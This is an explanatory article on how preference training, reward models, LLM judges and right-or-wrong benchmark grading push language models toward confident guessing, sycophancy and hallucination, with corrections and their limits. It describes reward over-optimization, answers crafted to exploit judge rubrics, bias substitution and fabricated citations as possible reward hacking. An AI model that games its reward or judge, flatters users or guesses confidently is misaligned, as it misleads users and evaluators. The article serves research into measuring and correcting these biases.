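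| Drift penalty (β) | Sounds confident when right | Sounds confident when wrong | Confident answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 54% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 76% | 66% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 98% | 60% |

In the last row, a preference of 52.5 to 47.5 has led him to sound confident almost every time, so his confidence has lost nearly all its value as a cue to accuracy. The wrong answers change most because those were the ones he used to hedge.

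These figures are invented for an idealized case. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training stops short of the optimum and that real reward models learn from limited data. A real score also responds to much besides tone, and some of that may favour accuracy. Still, finished models show some sign of the habit. When Hosking and colleagues compared models whose answers people rated equally good, Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the others. The models came from different companies, so RLHF may not be the cause.

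Under the same formula, a reward that favours accuracy makes replies more accurate. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-N sampling to an ordinary model. Generating more candidates made the chosen reply more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others.

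The effect of training also depends on the starting model. Under light training pressure, the probability of an unwanted behaviour shifts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its starting value. A model that almost never agrees with a false claim therefore shifts little toward agreeing.

### Past the peak

Optimizing answers more strongly against a reward model can eventually make them worse by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. This is called over-optimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

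Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. Its "gold" scores decided the winner in 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained much smaller reward models on the results. They then optimized language models against the small reward models and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

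For best-of-N sampling, the gain in the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d_KL × (α − β_G × d_KL)

Here d_KL is the square root of the average drift from the starting model, and α and β_G are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d_KL = α/(2β_G). At twice that distance, the answers are no better than before any optimization. The team fitted this curve on up to 1,000 candidates per question, and it also predicted the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a slower decline.

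Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If a score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, picking the highest-scoring answer partly selects for lucky errors. When errors vary as much as quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. This noise would only slow the gain, so it can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Wang and colleagues point to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Superficial features can dominate the scores of such answers.

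The drift penalty gave weak protection. In the team's setup it worked like stopping training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at any given amount of drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar curve fits models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts are the measure of quality. Smaller models, and those kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

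More preference pairs help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true score:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, K is the drift allowed, M is the number of preference pairs and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit, so allowing more drift stops helping once it exceeds what the data can support. If 2pM grows from 1,000 to a million, the limit set by the logarithm rises only from 3.7σ to 5.3σ. In experiments with up to 300,000 pairs and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

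In both sets of experiments, though, the "true" score came from another reward model, so they measure how well a small model can imitate a larger one's preferences, not whether those preferences follow the facts. With more data, a reward model matches its raters' approval more closely, including any approval of confident errors. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data in their analysis and still find a bias towards agreement.

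An answer key avoids this, as Wen's comparison showed, because it gives no credit for a persuasive tone. But Wang and colleagues note that a key checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as sound reasoning, so training on it can encourage models to guess.

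## Correcting raters and reward models for style

Developers can try to keep style from influencing approval when people rate answers, when a language model judges them, or when a reward model turns the judgments into scores. Each stage relies on what the previous one recorded. If a rater misses an error, the reward model is trained on a preference pair that doesn't show the error.

### Better conditions for raters

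The easiest change is to ask raters separately whether an answer is correct and how good it is. A rater can then mark a well-written answer as wrong without deciding how much the error should lower its overall rating. Hosking's crowdworkers were asked about facts separately and were allowed to use Google, yet they missed nearly all the factual errors in authoritative-sounding answers. Separate questions record the errors raters notice but don't seem to help them notice many more.

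A reference answer probably helps more. The EMBER annotators had one, and they graded hedged answers as accurately as plain ones. Extra time should help too, but the hours add up over a large dataset. One pass through the roughly 33,000 prompts in Ouyang's dataset takes 1,650 hours at three minutes each, and 8,250 hours at fifteen minutes each, which is about the time it took to read one passage in Wen's experiment.

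Experts know more facts, but only in their own fields, and the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers can't identify them by asking people how knowledgeable they feel. Skilled raters may also need more time, since the experienced readers in Wen's study still approved many wrong answers when given three minutes.

Instructions could also tell raters to give credit for honest doubt. A rating guide could adopt the order that Fein and colleagues proposed for reward models, which puts a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one, but raters can follow it only if they know which answers are wrong. "I don't know" is easier to handle, because anyone can recognise it and the guide can fix its score. But if raters notice only 20% of errors, then by the formula for guessing, "I don't know" would have to score 0.9 to make a guess worthwhile only when it is more likely right than wrong.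 A model that said "I don't know" to everything would then average 0.9, while a model that answered every question and got 40% right would average 0.88. Generous credit for doubt therefore makes sense only where raters catch a good share of the errors.

### Prompts for LLM judges

A developer can correct an LLM judge by rewriting its prompt, and can rerun the whole test to see what changed. Soumik compared nine strategies on the five judges whose length bias he measured. His baseline simply asked for a verdict with reasons. The main alternatives were:

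- reasoning step by step before giving the verdict
- scoring both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning
- asking twice with the order of the answers reversed, and calling a tie if the verdicts differ
- combining all of these in one prompt, run twice with the order reversed

He tested judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons that people had already judged, so a judge's score there measures how well it predicts human approval. He also used 200 LLMBar pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, which comes closer to testing whether a judge can disregard style. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the label.

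| Judge | MT-Bench, baseline | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, baseline | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

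The combined prompt gave the largest gains on MT-Bench, 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash. The paper is inconsistent about whether two or three of its gains remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, but both counts include these two. Gemini Flash with the combined prompt matched human judgments best, at about a tenth of a cent per judgment, roughly a fifteenth of what Claude cost.

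On LLMBar the same prompt lowered Llama's score by 13 points, GPT-4o's by 8 and Gemini Pro's by 7. Soumik blames the tie rule, which discards correct verdicts when one answer really is better. The rule may also inflate the judges' scores on MT-Bench. People called 24% of those comparisons ties, but four of the five judges called only 3% or 4% ties at baseline, so any strategy that produces more ties will match more human labels. Step-by-step reasoning alone did at least as well as the baseline for every judge on both tests, although most of its gains were small.

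Better agreement with people did not mean less attention to style. In another test, Soumik had a model write the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose, then showed each pair to the judge models in both orders. An unbiased judge would call a tie. On a scale where 0 is neutral and +1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini Pro scored +0.76, Gemini Flash +0.72, Claude +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Soumik and one volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. This is a weak measure of human taste, because it comes from only two people, who agreed on just 53% of the pairs.

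Reasoning lowered Claude's score to +0.49 and Gemini Pro's to +0.60. The combined prompt left Gemini Pro at +0.74 and raised Claude to +0.73. It also increased the preference for padded answers in four of the five judges. GPT-4o, which had been close to neutral, rose to +0.28. A rubric that gives points for completeness and depth may lead a judge to count extra words as evidence of those qualities. No strategy reduced the preference for longer answers across all the judges.

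### Specific rubrics

The problem may be the content of the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric as an explicit set of criteria for judging a model's output. It distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall verdict, from analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

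*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) explains how a vague rubric can fail. If a shop gives customers 30 days to return electronics and a chatbot tells a customer she has 60, a judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may still give the chatbot's answer a high score because it reads well.

Their method builds a more specific rubric from preference pairs. For each of 1,000 pairs, a language model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two answers differ. A program groups similar criteria, a model rewrites each group as a single criterion, and about 20 remain. The team then makes two kinds of repair.

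The first repair drops criteria that distinguish the answers but don't predict which one people chose. Length is an example, because answers often differ in length but the longer one may win only about half the time. Dropping such criteria raised the judges' accuracy at predicting human choices from 65.0% to 68.6%. Rubrics from five earlier methods scored between 67.5% and 68.7%, so the repair mostly brought the new rubric up to their level.

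The second repair rewrites criteria that are easy to game, for instance by adding a clause about what not to reward or a cap on the score. To find such criteria, one model reads a criterion and writes answers that should score highly while defeating its purpose. The judge scores them, and another model decides which are exploits without seeing the scores. Before the repair, 46.4% of these answers scored highly and were confirmed as exploits. Afterward the figure was 36.0%, and agreement between judges fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the team allowed agreement to fall further, to 0.488, the share fell to about 30%.

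Before repair, the specific rubric was easier to fool than two vaguer ones, which let through 30% and 33% of attacks. Roy and colleagues suggest that precise wording gives an attacker a precise target. The attack rates depend on the models involved. Human annotators confirmed 72.7% of the exploits that the second model had flagged. The rubrics also need a capable judge. The smallest judge predicted human choices worse with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

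A rubric that comes from people's choices can also reflect their preferences. If raters tend to choose confident answers, a criterion such as "sounds authoritative" will favor the chosen answer and pass the first repair. A criterion that tells the judge to compare the return period with the shop's policy helps only if the judge has the policy.

### Length penalties and separate scores

The remaining corrections act on the reward model or its score. The simplest subtracts something for every word:

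corrected reward = reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

If λ is 4, an answer of 200 tokens loses 8 points. ODIN, a 2024 design, tries to avoid choosing a penalty by hand. It gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. One tracks length, and the other is meant to capture quality independently of length. The language model trains only on the quality score.

Like the length correction in AlpacaEval, both approaches risk removing credit for completeness as well as for padding. Choosing training data that discourages long answers can also overcorrect, as it did with the newer reward models on mathematics problems.

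### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a trained reward model internally, without retraining it. Before scoring an answer, a reward model represents the question and answer as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that a simple property of a text often corresponds to a particular direction in this space.

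To find the direction for hedging, the team wrote the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the arrows for each version and took the difference between the averages. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the arrow for a new answer, the edit is

h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

The term p · h measures how far h points along p, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), an edit with α = 1 removes the part of h related to hedging and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (0, 4).

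The test for length bias used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, each with a correct solution of about 171 words, a padded version of that solution of about 477 words, and a wrong solution of about 184 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. None of the five models did, but the edit narrowed the gap, both for the older model, which scored padded solutions higher, and for newer ones, which scored them lower. The edit did not make the models worse at recognising the concise solutions.

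The edits had small side effects elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging edit. The benefit to accuracy was also small. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the average link between score and length within a problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

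After the hedging edit, every model preferred the plain version of an answer when it could pick out the right option and the hedged version when it could not. The penalty for hedging had apparently been masking information the models already had about which answers were doubtful.

Choosing α is delicate, though. The team also applied the edit in its test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels. The table gives the correlation between the label a model favoured and its accuracy:

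| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

A full-strength edit doubled the correlation for one model and removed most of it for the other two. A developer can find the right strength only by testing on questions with known answers.

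The edit did not work at all for some biases. The team could not make reward models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing some other harm. They suspect that in such cases the bias and the useful signal lie in nearly the same direction.

### Moving the pressure from one bias to another

A correction that works on the reward model can still fail once a language model trains on the corrected score. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how this happens. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and partly with quality. If the language model can no longer raise its score by writing more, it will learn to use whatever other feature still raises it.

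The group trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked reward model in the earlier tests, and subtracted a length penalty with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They repeated each setting four times. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on trivia questions that required a written answer fell from 56% to 41%, and the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the loss of accuracy on written answers.

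Without a length penalty, RLHF left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy. How it did so is less certain. The paper's explanation is that hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them. But accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and some of the fall may have come from cutting useful reasoning or from the size of the penalty. The result also comes from only one small model and one reward model.

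Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the problem in advance, and the paper proves this with a simple construction. The example here changes some of its signs to match the experiment. A reward model gives equal credit to length, confidence and accuracy, and the correction removes the credit for length. On the benchmark's answers the three features are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. What happens in training depends on how length goes together with the other features in the answers of the model being trained. In this idealised setting, with a drift penalty of 1, removing the credit for length changes each other feature by minus its correlation with length, in standard deviations:

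| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | More accurate, but also more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the benchmark are the same in all four rows, so the benchmark result is too. This would hold even if the benchmark's labels gave the true quality of every answer in it. A correction can also have no effect on training, and its outcome can depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias.

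The group then retested published corrections, using reward models to pick the best of several answers. One method, from 2025, adjusts scores according to the overall relationship between score and length. On AlpacaEval questions, it cut the average correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same question, and within questions the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers. These biases can appear because the overall correlation mixes differences between answers to the same question with differences between questions. The group's own editing method held up better, but it too made the chosen answers worse for one of the five reward models.

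Of the 30 published corrections the group surveyed, five, including those two, made answers worse in at least one setting. The papers on another twelve reported better answers after training but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The papers on the remaining thirteen did not measure whether training improved the answers. None of the papers measured how confident the trained model's answers sounded, although confidence is one of the features a length correction is most likely to change.

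*Reward Bias Substitution* makes four recommendations to anyone who proposes such a correction:

1. Train a model on the corrected reward, or use it to choose among many answers, and measure whether the resulting answers are better.
2. Track other features in those answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how the correction changes the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as halving the drift penalty.
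4. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

Sycophancy is worth tracking because a length penalty could encourage it. Among 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the group's own training runs, however, the length penalty did not measurably increase sycophancy.

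Passing these tests shows only that the pressure has not moved to any feature on the list. The first recommendation also requires a way to tell whether answers improved. The group could detect the fall in trivia accuracy because the trivia questions came with correct answers.

### Fair judgment without knowledge

In the earlier example of the formatted Almaty answer and the plain Astana one, a perfect correction for formatting raises the chance of a vote for Astana from 85% to 88% if the voter knows the capital, and from 44% to 50% if she doesn't. The voter who doesn't know is no longer biased towards the wrong answer, but her choice is no better than chance.

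Corrections can do somewhat better when style was keeping the judge from using knowledge it already had. This seems to be true of Claude's 13-point gain on LLMBar from reasoning first, and of the reward models that separated doubtful answers from sound ones after the hedging edit. But the gain is limited by what the judge knows or can look up.

Nor does a style correction remove the advantage of guessing, because raters can still miss an error in a plainly written answer.

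## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Grading against an answer key removes the rater's preferences from the score, but it still rewards guessing. Even when the grader notices every error, a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know" if its chance of being right exceeds the credit for "I don't know". Binary grading sets that credit to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average.

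Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this point to explain hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that after learning to predict text, a model still doesn't know many facts, and that tests that give nothing for "I don't know" then encourage it to guess at them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

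### Why abstaining never scores best

The proof is short. It assumes that the model knows the grading is binary but doesn't know which answers the key accepts.

1. "I don't know" earns 0, whatever the key contains.
2. Every possible key accepts at least one real answer. So if we add up, over all the candidate answers, the probability that each is right, the total is at least 1.
3. The number of candidates is finite, so at least one of them has a probability above 0. Its average score equals that probability, which is more than the 0 for abstaining.

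Guessing can score better than answering "I don't know" even when the guess is very unlikely to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses the example of a birthday. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, the guess "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 unknown birthdays, guessing would score about 3 points and produce about 997 false answers, while answering "I don't know" each time would score nothing and produce no false answers.

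The gain from guessing is larger on an ordinary test. Suppose two models take a 100-question exam and each can reliably answer 60 of the questions. On each of the other 40, either model's best guess has a 25% chance of being right. The first model abstains on all 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores 70 on average, with 30 wrong answers. A leaderboard that shows only the percentage correct will rank the second model higher, even though the models differ only in whether they guess.

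The proof covers only questions for which the answer key accepts some substantive answer. It doesn't apply where the official answer is "this can't be determined". It also establishes only which response scores highest, so it can't show that any actual model behaves this way.

Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't explain why guesses sound so confident. Hedging doesn't lower the score when answers are graded against a key, so the pressure to drop hedges must come from elsewhere, probably from raters and reward models that mark them down.

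### Why models have something to guess about

In a first stage called pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model learns them from examples and applies them to new sentences, but birthdays follow no pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

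The theory connects two tasks, writing a true statement and recognising one. Imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training text and half of random errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and we can count a statement as "judged true" if its probability is above a cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

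The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in real text. The middle term is tiny for birthdays because each question has 364 wrong dates. A model that recognises true birthdays no better than a coin toss must therefore get nearly all birthdays wrong when it writes them.

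How many such facts are there? An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing gives the answer. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next mention would concern somebody new is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Facts that the text states exactly once are a gauge of how many it never states at all. The share of once-seen facts is called the singleton rate, s, and the theorem puts a floor under the error rate:

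error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If the singleton rate is 20%, there are 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates, and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 18%. With a million examples, the correction for sample size grows to 12 percentage points and the minimum error rate drops to about 8%.

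A model can in principle remember a fact it has seen once, so its errors don't have to fall on the once-seen facts. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves a matching upper limit using a model that memorises every fact in its training data and picks at random among the possible answers to everything else. Its error rate is about 20% in the same example, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

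The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements.
- Each question has one correct answer, which chance picked from the possible answers independently of every other question, and there is only one way to write it.
- People ask the model questions with the same frequencies as in the training data.
- The model is calibrated in the sense that δ is small.

The first favors the model, since false statements in real training text should raise the error rate. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, simplified further by leaving out prompts and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version also did not define truth separately from the training documents, so anything those documents could contain counted as a fact.

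The assumption about δ matters most for what follows. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and the theorem permits this because such a model would have a large δ. The training text usually answers the questions it contains, and a model that imitates the text will answer about as often, even when it has no basis for an answer. The floor on errors therefore applies to a model straight out of pretraining. Later training can push the model away from imitation, and Kalai and colleagues write that a finished model should be poorly calibrated, meaning that its δ is large.

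In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When they deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, hallucination fell by half in some cases.

Pretraining penalizes a model, for each word, by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the model doesn't know someone's birthday, giving one date all the probability would bring an infinite penalty whenever that date was wrong. The best policy is to give each possible date its true probability, about 1 in 365. The model states a falsehood only when someone asks for an answer and it has to write down one date. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Shameless Guesses,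 Not Hallucinations* argues that pretraining itself rewards guessing, but its reason, that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, doesn't quite match how this penalty works.

The theory of once-seen facts doesn't explain every hallucination. Country capitals appear many times in training text and models rarely get them wrong, so the Almaty answer would need another explanation. Publishers' sites and other works' references also mention books and articles repeatedly, yet models have often invented titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models store these facts poorly, less reliably than a simple database of titles would.

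### What ten benchmarks give for "I don't know"

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, combined existing tests. The other two were for SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam. The four leaderboards together used ten benchmarks.

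| Benchmarks | How a model earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the key exactly | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Giving an answer equivalent to the key | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choosing the right option or giving an equivalent answer | None |
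| SWE-bench | Writing a software fix that passes the tests | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as avoiding commas | None |
| WildBench | Marks out of ten from an LLM judge | Some |

WildBench is the exception, but its rubric may discourage admitting uncertainty more than a plain zero would. The benchmark consists of real conversations with chatbots. Its rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a poor response that doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" seems to fit the description for 3 or 4.

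If so, a guess could score higher than an abstention under this rubric even when it is certain to be wrong and the judge is certain to notice. In the formula for guessing, by contrast, an error that the grader noticed earned nothing. Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues behaved much like such a judge, taking more off an answer's quality score for a refusal than for a factual error. But Kalai and colleagues inferred the rubric's effect from its wording and report no test in which a judge marked abstentions under it.

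LLM judges also decide whether answers match the key on Omni-MATH, MATH and part of Humanity's Last Exam. They sometimes accept wrong answers, particularly long ones, so a guess can earn credit either by being right or by being wrongly accepted.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but they were influential. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results on several, and OpenAI has published its own results on most. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. HELM also includes tests on which "I don't know" can be correct, though they aren't in the leaderboard that the review covered. In one, the question is who probably planted a bomb when the only evidence is that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene.

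Kalai and colleagues object that reporting calibration error as a second figure, as Humanity's Last Exam does, doesn't solve the problem, because a model could answer every question wrongly, attach "0% confident" to each answer, and get a perfect calibration score. A user who ignored the confidence figures would be misled every time.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the same questions

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and its grader marks each reply as right, wrong or unanswered. Its designers intended people to look at all three figures, but companies often quote only the share of right answers. Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

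| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models were given only the questions, the older model, o4-mini, was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Both differences were statistically significant. o4-mini's lead on the questions alone came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

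The first and third rows are also evidence that GPT-5-mini abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 points. Assuming it repeated the answers it had already been willing to give, about 9% of its extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had originally chosen to give.

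OpenAI had published figures for the same comparison in 2025. GPT-5-mini left 52% of questions unanswered, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini left 1% unanswered, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate differs by 11 points between the two runs, but the pattern is the same.

These results show that accuracy can rank two models in the wrong order, but not that benchmark scores made o4-mini guess, because the models' training differs in many ways that OpenAI hasn't described.

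### Whether benchmark scores shape training

Benchmarks affect models indirectly, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument in *Nature* is that developers use scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms, and to decide which version to release, so over time the methods that survive are those that do well on accuracy. If a developer finds a way to make a model abstain more, its headline score will often fall. When Kalai and colleagues tried one such method on four leading models, it reduced both errors and accuracy in all four.

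This is plausible, but outsiders can't observe those decisions. The review of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, and company reports show that developers care about the scores, but neither measures how much guessing the incentive causes. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it left most SimpleQA questions unanswered and scored below its predecessor on accuracy.

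The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* offers a hint in the other direction. It describes HalluHard, a test built on 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking, two Chinese open models that rival the leaders on other benchmarks, did worst among the reasoning models. This raised the suspicion that their developers had tuned them for benchmark scores, but the models may instead have less knowledge. Larger models generally hallucinated less in the same test, with rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5.

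The evidence is much better where right-or-wrong grading is the training signal itself. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, engineer Chris Hay compares reinforcement learning to giving out a cookie for each right answer, which leaves a model no reason to learn to say "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models, each with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. The reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.

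The team then gave the models unanswerable questions, either word problems with a key fact missing or factual questions such as where all the aliens are. Training could cut the rate at which a model declined such questions by more than 80%. Afterwards the four models declined between 0% and 16% of them, depending on the model and the test. Neither a benchmark leaderboard nor a human rater was involved in this drop.

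Replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, brought refusals back up in the three larger models. The reward was still either 0 or 1, so the problem with binary grading is that it counts "I don't know" as a failure, which a two-valued score doesn't have to do. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a binary reward meant to penalize only answers that contain false information, not abstentions.

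However, the repair by Shi and colleagues only taught the models to recognise defective questions. Refusing to answer a sound question still earned 0, even if the question was far too hard for the model, so guessing remained the better strategy.

### Raters, training examples and self-knowledge

Guessing can be rewarded even without right-or-wrong grading. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which two AI systems compete to be chosen by an evaluator who wants to pick the better informed one but has no answer key. One system knows the truth and the other doesn't. The uninformed system makes up an answer because a plausible one might be chosen. In the basic version of the model, its made-up answers have the same overall distribution as true answers, so the evaluator can't spot them by looking for answers suspiciously close to what she already believed.

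That describes Arena and preference-pair collection better than it describes an exam. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the case against right-or-wrong benchmarks and extends it to reward models and LLM judges. Raters and answer keys both discourage abstention, so we can't tell which of them led a finished model to guess just by observing that it does.

Example answers are a third source. In step 1 of the standard recipe, a model learns to imitate good answers. If those answers contain facts the model never learned, it may also learn to state things it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information lowered hallucination at first and later raised it.

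Invented references show how hard it is to separate these causes. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 900 questions of twelve versions of open models, some straight from pretraining and others from later stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before the later training and 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised fabrication much more in the versions with later training than in the others. A simple preference model that used only surface features, and had no information about whether sources existed, scored the output of the versions with later training higher 86% of the time because it contained more citations.

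These results would be expected if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had preregistered a sharper prediction, that the rise would be largest where the pressure to fabricate was greatest. That prediction failed. He concludes that reward is "possibly, but not proven" the cause, since models that have merely learned to follow instructions would also produce sources on request. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. He also notes that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes without separating them empirically.

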